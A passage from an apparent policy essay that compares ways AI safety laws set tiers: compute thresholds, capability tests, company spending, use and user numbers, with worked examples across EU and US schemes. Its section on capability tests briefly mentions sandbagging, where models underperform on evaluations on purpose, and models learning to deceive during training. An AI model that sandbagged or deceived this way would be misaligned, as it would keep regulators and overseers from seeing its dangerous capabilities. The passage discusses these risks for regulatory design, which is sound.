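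*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year as developers find ways to use less. A tenfold drop would take about 25 months at the slowest rate and less than seven at the fastest. That range is too wide for a legislature to write a reliable schedule for adjusting compute limits into law. Barnett warns that such limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

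Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs, so it picks up abilities that would otherwise take far more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model in such ways can save up to about 90% of the compute, and they want regulators to allow for this. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could then count as 2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed them, according to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

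A developer can also let a model spend more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, work this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the small version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold California was then considering.

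Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for using about 100 times less in training. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with that much extra compute would cost $1 to $10. That would be too expensive for a free chatbot, but a criminal group that needed 500 good answers would pay at most $5,000. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold doesn't count compute used when a model runs.

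Companies near a threshold can also dispute what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count compute twice if a run fails and restarts, and whether it should count the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because developers later fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) many times. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial data.

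Compute works best for rough sorting. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level separates leading companies from university projects. It is little help in distinguishing between two models that fall just above and just below it.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

No model had reached 10^26 operations of training compute when the Biden administration chose that threshold for an executive order in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first to exceed it. The paper projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. These counts leave out obscure models and count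 a trained model and all its later versions as one, so a regulator could face many more products.

A threshold could instead rise with the compute of the largest model. Heim and Koessler mention the option of setting it at a tenth of that amount. In Epoch AI's central projection, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would exceed such a threshold, few enough for a regulator to examine each one closely.

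A model doesn't become safer because others have grown larger. Suppose the largest model today took 10^27 operations to train and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 10^26. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, the threshold will be about 2.1 × 10^27 in two years. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, a model just below that threshold could match one that would take about 1.9 × 10^28 operations to train today. It would be exempt despite being far more capable than any model that exists now.

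Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains has the opposite problem, because the regulator would soon be supervising start-ups and university groups. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell by two-thirds each year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to catch, so a single threshold can't cover both new and known abilities. The most advanced models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before, so a threshold for catching those should rise as the frontier advances. If the concern is a known ability, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute, unless better defences have made it less harmful.

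Regulators could use tests to decide how far to lower a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting it whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. A study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says lawmakers should allow the measure itself to be replaced, as well as the number. The FRONTIER Act would rule out the adjustments that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, because it lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

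### Capability: closest to the risk, but late and uncertain

Testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen measures a dangerous capability directly. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how good society's defences are.

Test results come late, because testers need a model to test. By then the developer has already paid to build it, and thieves may have a copy. Barnett points out that once a dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to verify that its developer has deleted every copy.

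Test results are also uncertain, because even a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Heim and Koessler describe several ways to game the tests. A company could choose tests its model will do well on, or train the model to score badly on a benchmark while keeping the underlying skill. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

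Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that letting test results decide which developers a law covers would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would subject them to the law. American chemical companies had a similar reason to leave old chemicals untested. Maldonado wants Congress to have frontier models defined by their capabilities, but a developer would then have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, so some other measure would still have to determine who must run the tests.

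### Company size: regulating the developer

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the rules on the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the rules could apply before a company's first large training run.

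Their main argument is that many dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign state steal an algorithm that makes powerful models much easier to build, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

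Regulating the company also avoids arguments over what counts as a new model when developers constantly adjust and combine their models. Instead of reporting on each new model, a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

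A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would usually fail, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and because there are so few frontier companies that the split would be obvious. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count affiliates together.

A small laboratory with a dangerous model is a much harder case. Gains in efficiency make such laboratories more likely. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years. A laboratory could also start from a powerful model published by someone else, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*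 (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. If only a few such laboratories existed, a separate law might cover them. If there were many, governments might consider restricting who can possess powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident that governments should then invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

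### Use: suited to particular settings

Some harms depend mainly on where people use a system. An error rate that hardly matters in software that recommends films could kill people in an emergency department. If the tier depends on use, a regulator can ask for evidence that fits the setting, such as how often the software misjudges patients with chest pain.

A regulator can learn a product's declared use from its sales material. Actual use is much harder to check, especially for a general-purpose model, because people find many of its uses after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of the most worrying failures, such as a model learning to deceive, would probably arise during training. A hospital or employer using the model would have little chance of detecting them.

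They also argue that rules on use can burden far more people than rules on developers. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad. More careful drafting could prevent that, but users would still know less about a model than its developer does.

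Tiers can also be tied to the number of users, which is one of the Commission's criteria for systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study published by the Commission, links reach to harms such as bias, which matter more when many people rely on the same model. But nobody knows the number of users until after release, so it can't determine which precautions a developer takes during training.

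### Four developers under four schemes

Suppose four developers offer their products in both the EU and the United States:

- A laboratory with no revenue spent $2 billion on AI research in the past year and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which it gives away.
- A large company had $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over three years, spread evenly, and trained a model with the same compute.
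- A small laboratory trained a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 operations that is unusually good at biology.
- A software firm sells a tool that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue | Upper tier for models | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
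| Large company | Upper tier for models | Large developer | Very large developer | Full duties |
| Small biology laboratory | Basic duties for models, unless the Commission moves it up | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Maker of the triage tool | High-risk use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The schemes all give the same result for the large company because it exceeds every threshold for compute and money. They differ on the laboratory with no revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require revenue for their upper tiers, so the laboratory wouldn't need a safety framework under either. The EU's Act puts it in the upper tier because compute alone is enough, and Anthropic's proposal covers it because high spending can substitute for revenue.

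The biology laboratory's model is 20 percent below the EU's compute threshold and would need 12.5 times as much to reach the American one. The laboratory's basic duties in the EU don't include testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If someone noticed the danger, the Commission could move the model into the upper tier, but American officials could do nothing similar under the other three schemes. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply only to models above 10^26 operations.

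A lower threshold for biology would only partly solve this. The Biden administration's order, since revoked, set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A specialised model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations would have been 80 times above that threshold, but the threshold would not have applied to a general-purpose model that was good at biology. Heim and Koessler are unsure that such thresholds make sense. Specialised biology tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools.

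The triage tool is high-risk under the EU's Act because the Act lists emergency patient triage among its sensitive uses. The three American schemes address catastrophes, whereas a bad triage tool harms patients one at a time. The FDA might regulate the tool as a medical device. If the tool ran on a frontier model, that model's developer might have a safety framework, but the hospital couldn't learn from it whether the tool triaged patients well.

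### Combining measures

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first screen and tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, five of them dangerous, and a full test costs $2 million and catches 80 percent of the dangerous models it examines. Suppose also that 30 models, including four of the dangerous ones, are above the compute threshold. Testing those 30 would cost $60 million and find about three dangerous models. Testing all 1,000 would cost $2 billion and find four on average. Each additional dangerous model found would cost about $2.4 billion, so testing every model would make sense only if each one found threatened more than that in harm.

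A compute threshold can also determine which companies the rules cover, with duties that apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. A developer that had trained even one model above 10^26 operations would have to protect its algorithms and watch for sabotage across all its work. Such a rule would cover the laboratory with no revenue but still miss the biology laboratory.

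*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would grade AI systems on several measures and place each system in the highest tier that any measure indicates. The measures cover a system's capability, autonomy, setting, purpose and safety record. Compute sets only a minimum tier, and tests for dangerous abilities matter most in deciding whether a system belongs in the top tier. A developer couldn't lower its model's tier by calling it educational. The tiers are meant to control who may use a model, but a safety law could sort developers in the same way. The biology model could then reach the top tier because of its test results, and the triage tool could reach it because of its setting.

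Each added measure can also put harmless systems in too high a tier. If each of four measures wrongly places 10 percent of harmless systems in the top tier, and their errors are unrelated, about 34 percent will end up there. Covering only developers that meet two tests, as the FRONTIER Act does with revenue and spending, instead increases the number of dangerous developers missed. If each test misses 10 percent of them, again with unrelated errors, requiring both misses 19 percent. A reasonable compromise is to let any one measure trigger a cheap duty, such as a further test, and to reserve the expensive duties for models that do badly on that test.

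That approach could also help with small laboratories. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose the 970 below the compute threshold each took a quick biology test costing $20,000, and 5 percent of them went on to the full test. The total cost would be about $117 million. If the quick test had a 90 percent chance of flagging the one dangerous model in the group, the two tests together would find it 72 percent of the time. That comes to about $160 million for each dangerous model found, compared with $2.4 billion if every model in the group took the full test. The regulator would have to keep the quick test's questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them wrongly.
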